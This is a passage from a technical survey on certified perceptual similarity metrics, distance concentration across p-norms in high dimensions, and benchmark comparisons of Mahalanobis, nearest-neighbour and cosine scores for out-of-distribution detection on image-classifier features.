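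In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) provide a proof instead. They start from DreamSim, a metric that combines the features of several networks and is trained on the human choices in NIGHTS. They show that an attack can change an image in a way people don't notice, yet move it as far from the original in DreamSim as a picture of something else. They then train a new network f to imitate DreamSim's features. The layers of f give it a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and a final step scales the features to length 1.

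The metric is one minus the cosine similarity of the features. For a reference x with a closer variant A and a farther variant B, the gap between the two distances is

d(x, B) − d(x, A) = f(x)·(f(A) − f(B)).

This is a linear score in f(x), and a change to the reference moves f(x) no further than it moves the image. The margin certificate therefore gives a Euclidean radius of

(d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖₂.

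Computing this radius needs no random sampling. An earlier method, center smoothing, can certify existing metrics by adding noise to the images, but Ghazanfari and colleagues consider its bounds very loose because most perceptual metrics satisfy the triangle inequality only approximately. Croce and colleagues object that LipSim's guarantee reduces accuracy on unaltered images so much that its practical use is doubtful.

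LipSim certifies its perceptual metric only against pixel changes within a Euclidean ball, although perceptual metrics were meant to improve on Euclidean pixel distance. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) has the same limitation. It certifies perceptual hashes, which are short codes used to find near-copies of known images. For each matching pair, it gives a Euclidean radius within which no change to the query image can break the match. It can protect an existing hash without retraining it.

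### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a pile of material and measures the least work needed to turn one image into another. Moving one unit of brightness by one pixel takes one unit of work. Shifting the picture slightly therefore gives a smaller distance than moving the same brightness across the image, whereas p-norms do not account for how far brightness moves. Sen and colleagues found that a simpler version, which compares images as one-dimensional histograms, did not match what people notice. Their test does not show whether the two-dimensional version would do better.

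A Manhattan certificate also gives a Wasserstein certificate. Moving an amount m of brightness from one pixel to another counts as at least m toward the Wasserstein distance and changes the Manhattan norm by at most 2m, so a Manhattan radius of r guarantees a Wasserstein radius of r/2. One of the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 75.8% on CIFAR-10 at a Manhattan radius of 1, so its certified accuracy at a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 is at least as high. That radius is tiny, however, because shifting a CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness by one pixel moves about 1,500 units of brightness by one pixel, roughly 3,000 times what the radius allows.

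## Proofs and tests of distance concentration as p varies

A certificate covers small changes to one input, while a distance-based OOD detector compares an input with many training examples that may be far away. In high dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal, an effect known as distance concentration. If every input is about equally far from the training data, distance does little to help the detector tell OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. In 2001 Aggarwal and colleagues proposed choosing a smaller p to reduce the effect, but later tests and proofs support only part of their argument.

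### Why distances become nearly equal

If two random points in d dimensions have independent coordinates uniform between 0 and 1, their squared Euclidean distance is a sum of d squared differences, each with mean 1/6 and standard deviation 0.197. The mean of the sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only as √d because high and low terms partly cancel. The standard deviation of the squared distance is therefore 1.18/√d times its mean. Taking the square root halves small relative changes, so the standard deviation of the distance itself is about 0.59/√d times its mean.

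The standard deviation of the distance is 19% of the typical distance in 10 dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it is 1.1%, with a typical distance of 22.6 and a standard deviation of 0.24.

The same argument works for other values of p. If |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the p-norm distance has a relative standard deviation of about

σ / (p μ √d).

Changing p changes the constant in front of 1/√d, but not the 1/√d itself. (The √d in the limits on randomized smoothing has a different cause, since there an attacker can push every coordinate in the same direction.)

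Beyer and colleagues (1999) raised the problem for database searches in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Research on this problem often uses the relative contrast, which is the difference between a query's distances to its farthest and nearest points, divided by the distance to the nearest. When this ratio is close to zero, the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point, and a small error in the data can change which point is nearest.

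A related problem is hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbours of an exceptionally large share of the other points. *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* (Flexer and Schnitzer, 2015) lists outlier detection among the tasks that hubs make harder.

### When concentration harms a detector

Concentration does not harm every detector. Two simple calculations, which none of these papers makes, show what determines whether it does. Suppose normal inputs have independent coordinates between −1 and 1, and a detector flags inputs far from the centre in Euclidean distance.

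In the first case, OOD inputs are 5% larger in every coordinate. In 10 dimensions this difference is hard to detect because lengths already vary by 14%, and the AUROC is about 60%. In 3,072 dimensions lengths vary by only 0.8%, so the difference is easy to detect and the AUROC is above 99.99%. Concentration helps because it narrows the spread of both groups while their averages stay 5% apart.

In the second case, only 10 coordinates are unusual, with twice the normal range. The AUROC is above 99% with those coordinates alone, but falls to 66% when 3,062 ordinary ones are added, because their random variation obscures the difference. A distance threshold therefore works less well in high dimension when the OOD inputs differ from normal ones in few coordinates.

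### The case for a small p

*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (Aggarwal et al., 2001) compares distances for different values of p, including values below 1 (fractional p-norms). It mainly recommends Manhattan distance over Euclidean distance for high-dimensional data, and also suggests that fractional p-norms could further improve standard clustering methods.

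Part of the case was a formula for two random points x₁ and x₂ in the unit cube, which Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, restate. As d grows, the average difference between the two points' lengths approaches

G × d^(1/p − 1/2) / ((p + 1)^(1/p) × √(2p + 1)),

where G is a constant that does not depend on p. In the Euclidean norm the power of d is zero, so the difference stays the same size however many dimensions there are. In the Manhattan norm it grows as √d, and for p = 1/2 it grows as d^1.5. On this measure, a smaller p separates the points better.

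A fractional p-norm isn't a true norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum (1, 1) has length (1 + 1)² = 4, which is more than 1 + 1. The half-gap certificate for nearest prototype classifiers relies on the triangle inequality, so it does not apply to these lengths.

### Nearest-neighbour tests on real data

*Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) tested the proposal with p = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 10 and infinity. The first test used 10,000 random points in a cube of up to 200 dimensions. A smaller p gave a higher relative contrast. But the contrast fell with dimension in much the same way for every p, and beyond about 10 dimensions the differences between the values of p shrank too.

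They then used each p in a nearest neighbour classifier on 25 public databases, which provided 37 two-class problems. The databases had 4 to 5,000 attributes and 90 to 130,064 cases. For each problem they tried 3, 5, 7 and 11 neighbours, three ways of scaling the data and three measures of quality, for a total of 36 comparisons.

In each comparison, a Friedman test ranked the eight values of p on every problem and checked whether their average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. A follow-up Nemenyi test identified the values significantly worse than the best. Manhattan distance ranked first in 18 comparisons, p = 0.5 in 15 and Euclidean distance in three. None of these three was ever significantly worse than the best. On average, p = 0.01 and the maximum norm did worst, although p = 0.01 has the highest relative contrast.

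However, the Nemenyi test is not very sensitive. With eight methods and 37 problems, two average ranks must differ by about 1.7 places to be significantly different. Mirkes and colleagues also used a more sensitive Wilcoxon test to compare pairs of values of p for 11 neighbours. They found no significant difference between p = 0.5 and p = 1. Seven of the nine tests comparing Manhattan and Euclidean distance gave a p-value below 0.05, mostly in favour of Manhattan. They did not correct for the number of tests, but three of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for all 27 tests in that group. The data therefore support a small advantage for Manhattan over Euclidean distance, but no further advantage from going below p = 1.

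Tyukin and colleagues repeated some of these tests. The table gives the accuracy with 11 neighbours on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Attributes | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 34 | 85.2% | 91.2% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| Sonar | 60 | 70.2% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 76.0% | 71.2% |
| Musk 2 | 166 | 94.5% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
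| Madelon | 500 | 51.0% | 62.6% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Gisette | 5,000 | 77.9% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 59.1% |

The choice of p can matter for a particular dataset, although no single value is best for every dataset. Relative contrast is a poor guide to the best p because it measures how much distances vary, whether or not that variation is related to the classes.

In the earlier example with 10 unusual coordinates out of 3,072, the AUROC is about 54% for p = 0.1, 59% for the Manhattan norm, 66% for the Euclidean norm and at least 99.9% for the maximum norm. Ranking the four norms by contrast would reverse this order. The maximum norm does well because an unusual coordinate can exceed 1, which no normal coordinate does. Other data would favour a small p, which limits the effect of a few extreme values.

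The number of attributes is also a poor guide to how much distances concentrate. Copying every attribute ten times adds no information and leaves the relative contrast unchanged. Mirkes and colleagues therefore estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary. One estimate counts the principal components whose variance is at least a tenth of the largest. It gives 25 for Gisette, which has 5,000 attributes, but 362 for Madelon, which has 500. Only six of the datasets that Tyukin and colleagues retested have an intrinsic dimension above 10 by this estimate, so the retest gives limited evidence about high dimensions. A fractional p was the outright winner on just one of the six, Madelon, where only five of the 500 attributes are informative.

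### A bound that holds for every p

Tyukin and colleagues prove that no choice of p can prevent concentration for a broad class of distributions. They make three assumptions:

- The coordinates are independent and identically distributed, and their absolute value is not constant.
- Very large values are rare enough. Any bounded distribution qualifies, as do the normal and exponential distributions.
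- Values very close to zero are rare enough, which also means that no coordinate is exactly zero with positive probability.

Let μ now be the mean of |xᵢ|^p. The typical length of a random vector x is then (dμ)^(1/p). The theorem states that the length lies within a fraction t of this value with probability at least

1 − 2 exp(−d × f(t)),

where f(t) is positive and does not depend on p. The chance of a deviation therefore falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, at a rate that has the same lower limit for every p. For bounded coordinates this covers all p from just above zero to infinity. For unbounded ones it covers p up to a limit set by how quickly large values become rare.

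The proof uses the fact that a vector's length is at least 1 + t times the typical length exactly when the sum of its |xᵢ|^p is at least (1 + t)^p times the sum's mean. Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, shows that the probability of this falls exponentially with the dimension d for each fixed p.

Lengths still concentrate when p is very small. As p approaches 0, (1 + t)^p approaches 1, so even a slight excess in the sum counts as a large deviation in length. But |xᵢ|^p also approaches 1 for every non-zero coordinate, so the terms vary less. The two effects cancel, and the rate of concentration approaches a positive limit that depends on the logarithms of the coordinates.

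For coordinates uniform between −1 and 1, Tyukin and colleagues give an explicit bound. The probability that a vector is longer than typical by a fraction t or more is at most

[(1 + t)(1 − ln(1 + t))]^d.

For a 20% deviation, t is 0.2 and the expression in square brackets is 1.2 × (1 − 0.182), or 0.981. Its 200th power is about 0.0225, and its 1,000th power is 5.8 in a billion. So in 200 dimensions, at most about one vector in 44 is 20% too long, whatever the value of p.

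This bound covers only vectors that are too long, and it applies to their distance from the centre of the cube, not to the distance between two random points. It is also very loose for larger p. In the Euclidean norm, a 20% excess in length in 200 dimensions is more than six standard deviations, so the true probability is far below 0.0225.

### How much a smaller p gains

For small deviations, the rate does depend on p. Tyukin and colleagues show that for a vector in the cube, the probability of a deviation of t or more in either direction is at most about

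2 exp(−d (0.5 + p) t²).

The rate is 2.5 for the Euclidean norm, 1.5 for the Manhattan norm and close to 0.5 for very small p. A smaller p therefore weakens concentration, as Aggarwal and colleagues claimed, but the rate never falls below 0.5 and d still multiplies it.

The 2001 formula leads to the same conclusion once we divide it by the typical length, a step that Tyukin and colleagues do not spell out. The typical length of a vector in the cube is d^(1/p) / (p + 1)^(1/p), so the average difference between two lengths, relative to that length, is

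G / √((2p + 1) d).

The factor 2p + 1 is twice the rate 0.5 + p. The large power of d in the original formula has gone because the lengths grow faster than the differences between them. Compared with the Euclidean norm, even the smallest p can increase the relative difference by a factor of at most √5, or about 2.24. Tyukin and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction more generally by noting that the 2001 result concerns an average difference while theirs concerns a probability, and that the two divide by different powers of d.

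The rate for the distance between two random points in the cube is (2 + 4p)/(5 + p) instead of 0.5 + p. The table uses the rates to calculate the relative standard deviation of such distances and includes a column for normally distributed coordinates.

| p | Uniform, 200 dimensions | Uniform, 3,072 dimensions | Normal, 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
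| 1 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Lowering p from 2 to 0.1 raises the relative variation in distances by 3.1 percentage points in 200 dimensions but only 0.8 in 3,072, which fits the shrinking differences that Mirkes and colleagues observed. With p = 0.1, distances in 3,072 dimensions vary about as much, relative to their mean, as Euclidean distances in 1,000 dimensions. The last column shows that a smaller p does not always mean more contrast, since distances vary least around p = 2 when coordinates are normal.

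### Coordinates that are exactly zero

The third assumption fails if each coordinate is exactly zero with some positive probability. Tyukin and colleagues prove that concentration can then be avoided, because for any sufficiently large d there is a p small enough that the length is unlikely to be near its typical value.

As p approaches zero, |xᵢ|^p approaches 1 for every non-zero coordinate and stays at 0 for the others. The sum therefore approaches the number of non-zero coordinates, and raising it to the power 1/p greatly magnifies small differences in that number. Suppose a vector has 384 coordinates and each is zero half the time. On average 192 are non-zero, with a standard deviation of about 10. With p = 0.01, a vector with 202 non-zero coordinates is about 160 times as long as one with 192.

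Zeros of this kind are common in neural networks that use ReLU. Tyukin and colleagues simulated 5,000 vectors with 384 independent coordinates, once with normally distributed values and once with ReLU applied. The table gives the share of vectors whose length was within 10% of the typical value.

| p | Without ReLU | With ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 60.1% |
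| 1 | 100% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 86.3% | 62.0% |

They scaled the non-ReLU vectors to a Euclidean length of 1, so the 100% at p = 2 is automatic. Even so, the two columns differ strikingly at small p.

Avoiding concentration in this way probably helps an OOD detector little, though the paper does not discuss this. Raising every sum to the power 1/p spreads the lengths out but does not change their order, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. A detector with a very small p therefore ranks vectors almost entirely by their number of non-zero coordinates. That count varies by about 5% in the simulated ReLU vectors, while the sum of squares, which gives the Euclidean ranking, varies by about 11%.

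Tyukin and colleagues themselves warn that the result needs care when data points far outnumber dimensions. Many vectors must then have the same number of non-zero coordinates, so for small p their lengths fall into a limited number of clusters.

The effect also depends on the zeros being exact. If the same coordinates equal 0.001 instead, the uniform bound applies again and the lengths concentrate once d is large enough. Adding a few zeros to ordinary data is enough to remove concentration at small p. Tyukin and colleagues replaced 1% of the entries with zeros in one experiment on gene measurements. A standard statistical test could not distinguish the altered data from the original, but the lengths at small p clearly behaved differently.

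### What carries over to network features

Distance-based OOD detectors mostly compare feature vectors. Tyukin and colleagues, however, limit their theorems to independent, identically distributed coordinates, and their ReLU experiment uses simulated vectors rather than features from a trained network. Mirkes and colleagues ran their tests mainly on tables of measurements. Applying these results to features therefore requires some inference beyond what either paper shows.

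Features are correlated, so 512 of them do not act like 512 independent coordinates. For normally distributed features whose principal directions have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, a standard calculation shows that Euclidean distances concentrate about as much as they would with

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

independent coordinates. If all 512 variances are equal, this number is 512 and distances vary by 3%. If ten directions share all the variance equally, it is 10 and distances vary by 22%. Real features probably lie between these extremes. For example, Mirkes and colleagues list a set of 13,233 face photographs described by 128 numbers each, and their more stable estimates of its intrinsic dimension range from 14 to 57.

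The same formula implies that Mahalanobis distance concentrates more than Euclidean distance, because its rescaling raises the effective number of coordinates to the full 512. But rescaling also makes OOD inputs easier to detect if they differ from normal ones mainly in directions where the training data hardly vary.

Features also form clusters by class, because training pushes the classes apart. Suppose each of 512 features varies independently within a class with a standard deviation of 1, and two classes differ by 1 in the mean of every feature. The distance between two images is then about 32 if they are from the same class and about 39 if they are from different classes, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. The distances within each group are nearly equal, but the two groups hardly overlap. A detector would benefit in the same way if OOD inputs lay proportionally farther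 from every class, but the theorems don't determine whether they do.

The exception for exact zeros applies to fewer distances than the number of zeros in the feature vectors suggests. The difference between two feature vectors is normally zero in a coordinate only if both values are zero. If each is zero half the time, independently of the other, that happens in a quarter of the coordinates. If a detector measures distance to a class average instead, exact zeros almost disappear, because the average is above zero for any feature that is active in at least one training image of that class.

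## Benchmark comparisons of distances for out-of-distribution detection

To find out which distance works best on a trained network's features, researchers compute these features for normal and OOD images and compare the error rates of several scores. Most of these scores are variations on four simple algorithms.

### Four ways to score a feature vector

Each algorithm starts from the feature vectors of the training images, usually taken from the last layer before the class scores. Let z be the feature vector of a new image.

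- Euclidean distance to class means: average the training vectors of each class, then take the distance from z to the closest average.
- Mahalanobis distance: compute the class averages μ_c, subtract from every training vector the average of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the differences. The score is the smallest value of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over all classes c.
- k-th nearest neighbour: compute the Euclidean distance from z to every training vector, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest.
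- Cosine similarity: take the largest cosine of the angle between z and any class average (or any training vector).

A high value of any of the first three scores suggests an OOD input, as does a low value of the fourth. The Mahalanobis formula gives the squared distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

The Mahalanobis score models each class as a Gaussian with its own centre and a shape shared by all classes, whereas the nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. A short distance from the feature vector z to its k-th nearest training vector means that z lies in a dense region. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, showed that the nearest-neighbour score works well on deep features, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. The score does not need the whole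 training set, since the FPR95 was 54.3% with a random 1% of ImageNet and k reduced to 10, compared with 54.7% for the full set.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance become equivalent once every vector has length 1. For two such vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖₂² = ‖u‖₂² + ‖v‖₂² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so a larger cosine always means a smaller distance. Nearest-neighbour search therefore gives the same ranking with either measure. Distances to class averages are a partial exception, because the average of several unit vectors is shorter than 1. Suppose z has a cosine of 0.8 with two class averages, one of length 0.9 and the other of length 0.6. The squared distances are 0.37 and 0.40, so z is closer to the class whose vectors point in more similar directions. Rescaling the averages to length 1 removes the difference.

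Mahalanobis distance can disagree strongly with both. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1 within each class. One input differs from its class average by (10, 0) and another by (0, 5). Their Euclidean distances are 10 and 5, so the first looks more unusual. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 5, so the second looks more unusual, because the first input is one standard deviation from the average and the second is five.

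Mahalanobis distance also stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, such as rescaling one of them, because the covariance matrix changes to match. Euclidean distance depends on the scale of each feature, which results from training and isn't tuned for OOD detection.

### Which directions separate OOD inputs

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) tested whether this rescaling helps on real features. It used CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, and measured the AUROC along each principal direction of the features. The directions in which the training data varied most contributed most to Euclidean distance but separated the two datasets least. Mahalanobis distance removed this bias by dividing by the variances, and did much better.

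Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the directions useful for detection vary between networks. They recomputed the FPR95 using only the highest-variance directions, then only the lowest-variance ones. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. Some networks needed only a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all of them. A large average difference between normal and OOD inputs along many directions did not guarantee a low FPR95, since the scores may vary a lot within each group.

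They separate the two influences by writing the squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean distance times a stretch factor,

W = Σ pᵢ/λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and pᵢ is the share of the squared Euclidean distance that lies along it. In the two-feature example, the first input has a squared Euclidean distance of 100 and a stretch of 1/100, while the second has 25 and 1. Among normal images, Janiak and colleagues found that the two factors usually offset each other: inputs far from their class average tended to be displaced in directions with high variance.

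### Feature length and nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues rescale every feature vector to length 1 before searching for neighbours. They tested this step by leaving it out on an ImageNet network trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. Rescaling lowered the FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points to 38.5%, so the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of OOD images without it.

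Differences in vector length can make an OOD image look more normal than a normal one. Suppose a normal image has a feature vector of length 30, and the nearest training vector has the same length and points 30° away. The Euclidean distance between them is 15.5. An OOD image has a vector of length 5, at a right angle to the nearest training vector, which has length 10. Their distance is only 11.2, so the OOD image seems more normal. When all the vectors are scaled to unit length, the distances become 0.52 for the normal image and 1.41 for the OOD image.

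Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to normal images having longer feature vectors than OOD images, which makes the distances among normal images large. But Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that natural OOD photographs often had longer vectors than ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise images tended to have shorter ones.

The 61-point gain probably also depends on the training loss. A contrastive loss compares only the directions of vectors that a small additional network computes from the features, so it does little to control the features' lengths. A contrastively trained network was also an extreme case in Müller and Hein's tests, with an FPR95 of 95.5% using ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 44.5% after rescaling.

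### Why uneven lengths break the Gaussian model

Mahalanobis distance is already supposed to account for the spread of the data, so it is less obvious why rescaling should help. Müller and Hein trace the problem to the score's assumptions that the features of each class are normally distributed and that every class has the same covariance matrix.

If the first assumption held, feature lengths would hardly vary within a class. For a Gaussian cloud with variances λᵢ and mean coordinates μᵢ along its principal directions, the squared length has

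mean Σ(λᵢ + μᵢ²) and variance Σ(2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ).

With 1,024 directions and every λᵢ and μᵢ equal to 1, the length varies by only about 2%. Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the 1,024 features of SwinV2-B, an image classifier, and the samples' lengths also varied little. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, and extreme values were more common than in a normal distribution.

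Length differences between classes undermine the second assumption, that all classes share one covariance matrix. Suppose the vectors of class A are twice as long as those of class B and vary twice as much in every direction. If B has a variance of 1 in each direction, A has a variance of 4. With equally many images in each class, the shared estimate is 2.5. A typical in-distribution image then has a squared distance per direction of 1.6 if it belongs to A and 0.4 if it belongs to B. An OOD image near B that deviates by 1.5 of B's standard deviations in every direction has a squared distance per direction of 0.9. That is more than twice the typical value for B, but a threshold that accepts most images of class A must also accept this one. Rescaling the vectors to unit length makes the two classes equally spread, so a single covariance matrix fits both.

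Müller and Hein measure the mismatch by rescaling the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction, then comparing each class's variance with it along random directions. They average the squared difference over directions and classes. The two-class example has a value of 0.36. SwinV2-B had 0.26, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 51%. Scaling the features to unit length lowered the value to 0.12, or a difference of about 35%. For a vision transformer trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, the value was 0.05 with or without this scaling to unit length.

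At the 95% threshold, the detector wrongly rejected normal images from 634 of the 1,000 classes before rescaling to unit length and from 728 after it. If every image had the same 5% chance of rejection, we would expect about 920 classes to have at least one rejection, given 50 test images per class. So rescaling made the errors more even but did not remove the bias against some classes.

A detector's score can depend so strongly on the length of the feature vector that very strange inputs look normal. In one experiment, Müller and Hein multiplied SwinV2-B's feature vectors for OOD images by a constant and left the normal ones unchanged. When they doubled the length of the OOD vectors, the detector caught every OOD image, but when they halved it, the detector accepted all of them as normal. The detector also accepted a vector of zeros.

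A vector of zeros can pass as normal under the Mahalanobis distance if its squared distance to some class average is not much above 1,024. That is the average squared distance from a training vector to its own class average, and it equals the number of features because each direction contributes 1 on average. Nearly all of this distance comes from ordinary variation spread over many directions, which a vector of zeros lacks.

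Images of a single colour tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors had failed many of 17 simple tests with artificial images such as noise and plain colours. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of the images. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed 10 of the tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a network based on CLIP. When the features were scaled to unit length, both networks passed all 17.

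### Results for 44 networks

Müller and Hein compared Mahalanobis++, their name for the Mahalanobis score on unit-length features, with other scores on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, without retraining any of them. The OOD images came from five datasets in the OpenOOD benchmark, which include images of textures, plants and animals. One of the five is NINCO, whose creators removed any images that show ImageNet classes.

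The table gives averages over the 44 networks. Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021. It subtracts the squared distance from z to the average of all the training data, computed with the covariance matrix of the whole dataset. The last row uses the classifier's highest class probability instead of a distance. The cosine figure is the mean of the individual results in the paper.

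| Score | FPR95, five sets | AUROC, five sets | FPR95, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 89.1% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9% | 91.2% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 89.8% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 90.4% | 43.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, unit length | 48.9% | 86.6% | 61.5% |
| Cosine similarity | | | 53.1% |
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 85.0% | 58.9% |

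The NINCO column helps separate the effect of ignoring length from the effect of adjusting for the variance in each direction. Cosine similarity only ignores length, and its FPR95 was 53.1%. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance only adjusts for variance, and it did about equally well at 53.8%. Doing both lowered the FPR95 to 42.9%, so each step lowered it by about 10 percentage points when the other was already in place. The combination beat cosine similarity on 42 of the 44 networks.

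Scaling features to unit length improved Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. It lowered FPR95 over the five OOD sets by an average of 7.6 points, or 6.6 points without the contrastively trained ResNet-50, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Many of the networks belong to the same few families, so they are not 44 independent tests.

The three exceptions were another ResNet-50, which got worse by 2.5 points, and two vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, which got worse by 2.6 and 2.9 points. The augreg networks' features already had similar lengths and were close to normally distributed, so rescaling had little to correct.

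Two networks with the same architecture and pretraining but different fine-tuning on ImageNet show how much the features matter. The augreg version classified 84.5% of images correctly and had an FPR95 of 25.7% with ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The other version was slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 was 54.2%. Rescaling the features to unit length changed the FPR95s to 28.3% and 38.2%, respectively, closing about two thirds of the gap.

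### Two summaries of feature geometry

Janiak and colleagues settled on two properties of the training features for predicting, without any OOD data, how well Mahalanobis distance will work.

The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates in how many directions the data vary around a typical point. Let r₁ to r_k be the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours. The estimate is

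m = −1 / (average of ln(r_j/r_k) over j = 1, …, k),

and Janiak and colleagues average it over the dataset with k = 50. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance r grows as r^m. In two dimensions, the 25th neighbour is then typically 71% as far away as the 50th, but in ten dimensions it is 93% as far. Neighbours at nearly equal distances therefore indicate a high dimensionality.

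The second is the slope s of the within-class variances. It comes from sorting the variances along the principal directions from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms. A slope of −0.01 means that each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before it. Over 768 directions, the largest variance would be about 2,100 times the smallest. Mahalanobis distance divides by these variances, so a steep slope gives some directions far more weight than others.

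Across the networks tested, the product m|s| correlated strongly with the error rates of three versions of Mahalanobis distance, and lower values went with better detection. Janiak and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which data that vary in few directions need very compact classes. The product only partly fits that description, because it also implies that, for a given m, flatter variances go with better detection. The correlation does not show that changing m or s in a given network would improve its detector.

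### Changing feature lengths by degrees

Unit length removes all information about length. Janiak and colleagues make this adjustable by replacing each feature vector z with

z / ‖z‖₂^β,

which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖z‖₂ to ‖z‖₂^(1 − β). They then compute the class averages, the covariance matrix and the scores from the new vectors. The table shows what happens to two vectors of lengths 10 and 40.

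| β | New lengths | Longer divided by shorter |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 and 1,600 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 and 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 and 6.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.025 | 4, in reverse order |

Scaling all vectors equally does not change Mahalanobis distance, so their lengths matter only relative to each other. A β between 0 and 1 reduces the differences in length, and a negative β exaggerates them. A β above 1 reverses the order of the lengths, so the longest vectors become the shortest, although the paper describes it as moving long vectors towards length 1.

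The best β varied widely between networks and between OOD sets, over a search range from −2 to 2. Since the OOD inputs are unknown in practice, Janiak and colleagues choose β from the training data. They compute m|s| for each β on a grid and select the β at the most pronounced turning point inside the range. This point is usually a maximum, but for some networks it is a minimum. The rule is therefore hard to derive from the finding that networks with a lower m|s| detect better. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation across networks need not identify the best β for a single network, so the case for the rule rests mainly on its results.

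They tested it on 12 vision transformers with the same five OOD sets as Müller and Hein. The average FPR95 was 37.2% for unchanged features, 36.0% for features scaled to unit length and 35.3% for the chosen β. For relative Mahalanobis distance, the corresponding averages were 37.2%, 36.1% and 35.8%. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 40.1%.

The chosen β beat both fixed settings on seven of the 12 networks, tied with one of them on another, and lost slightly on most of the rest. Its main benefit may be avoiding the worse fixed setting. On two of the vision transformers, unit length raised the FPR95 by about three points, and the chosen β avoided almost all of that increase. Always using the better of the two fixed settings for each network would give an average of 35.5%, almost the same as with the chosen β.

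Normalizing to unit length also improved results much less than in the larger study, by 1.2 points compared with 7.6. The 12 networks did not include the convolutional and Swin networks on which Müller and Hein found many of their largest improvements.

### Training losses that change the features

Changing the training loss can matter more than changing the distance. Sun and colleagues report four combinations of training loss and distance for the same architecture, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. The table gives the FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets.

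| Training loss | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Replacing Mahalanobis distance with the nearest-neighbour score lowered the FPR95 by 8.8 points in the first row and 5.5 in the second. Switching to a contrastive loss lowered it by 21.4 points with Mahalanobis distance and 18.1 with the nearest-neighbour score. These reductions overstate the effect of the loss itself, because the contrastive networks were trained for 500 epochs and the others for only 100. The Mahalanobis figure in the second row also comes from an extension of the SSD detector, which rescales features to unit length.

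Sehwag and colleagues compared supervised and self-supervised training, using Mahalanobis distance and the same number of epochs for both. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUROC was 55.3% after supervised training and 69.6% after self-supervised contrastive training, which uses no labels. A contrastive loss that uses labels raised the AUROC to 72.1%.

Changing only the temperature of a contrastive loss, which controls how strongly small differences in similarity count, can change the result. In a test with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, raising the temperature from 0.001 to 0.5 raised the AUROC from 66.7% to 89.5%. Classification accuracy also rose, from 70.8% to 90.5%, so the network was learning better features in general, not only for OOD detection.

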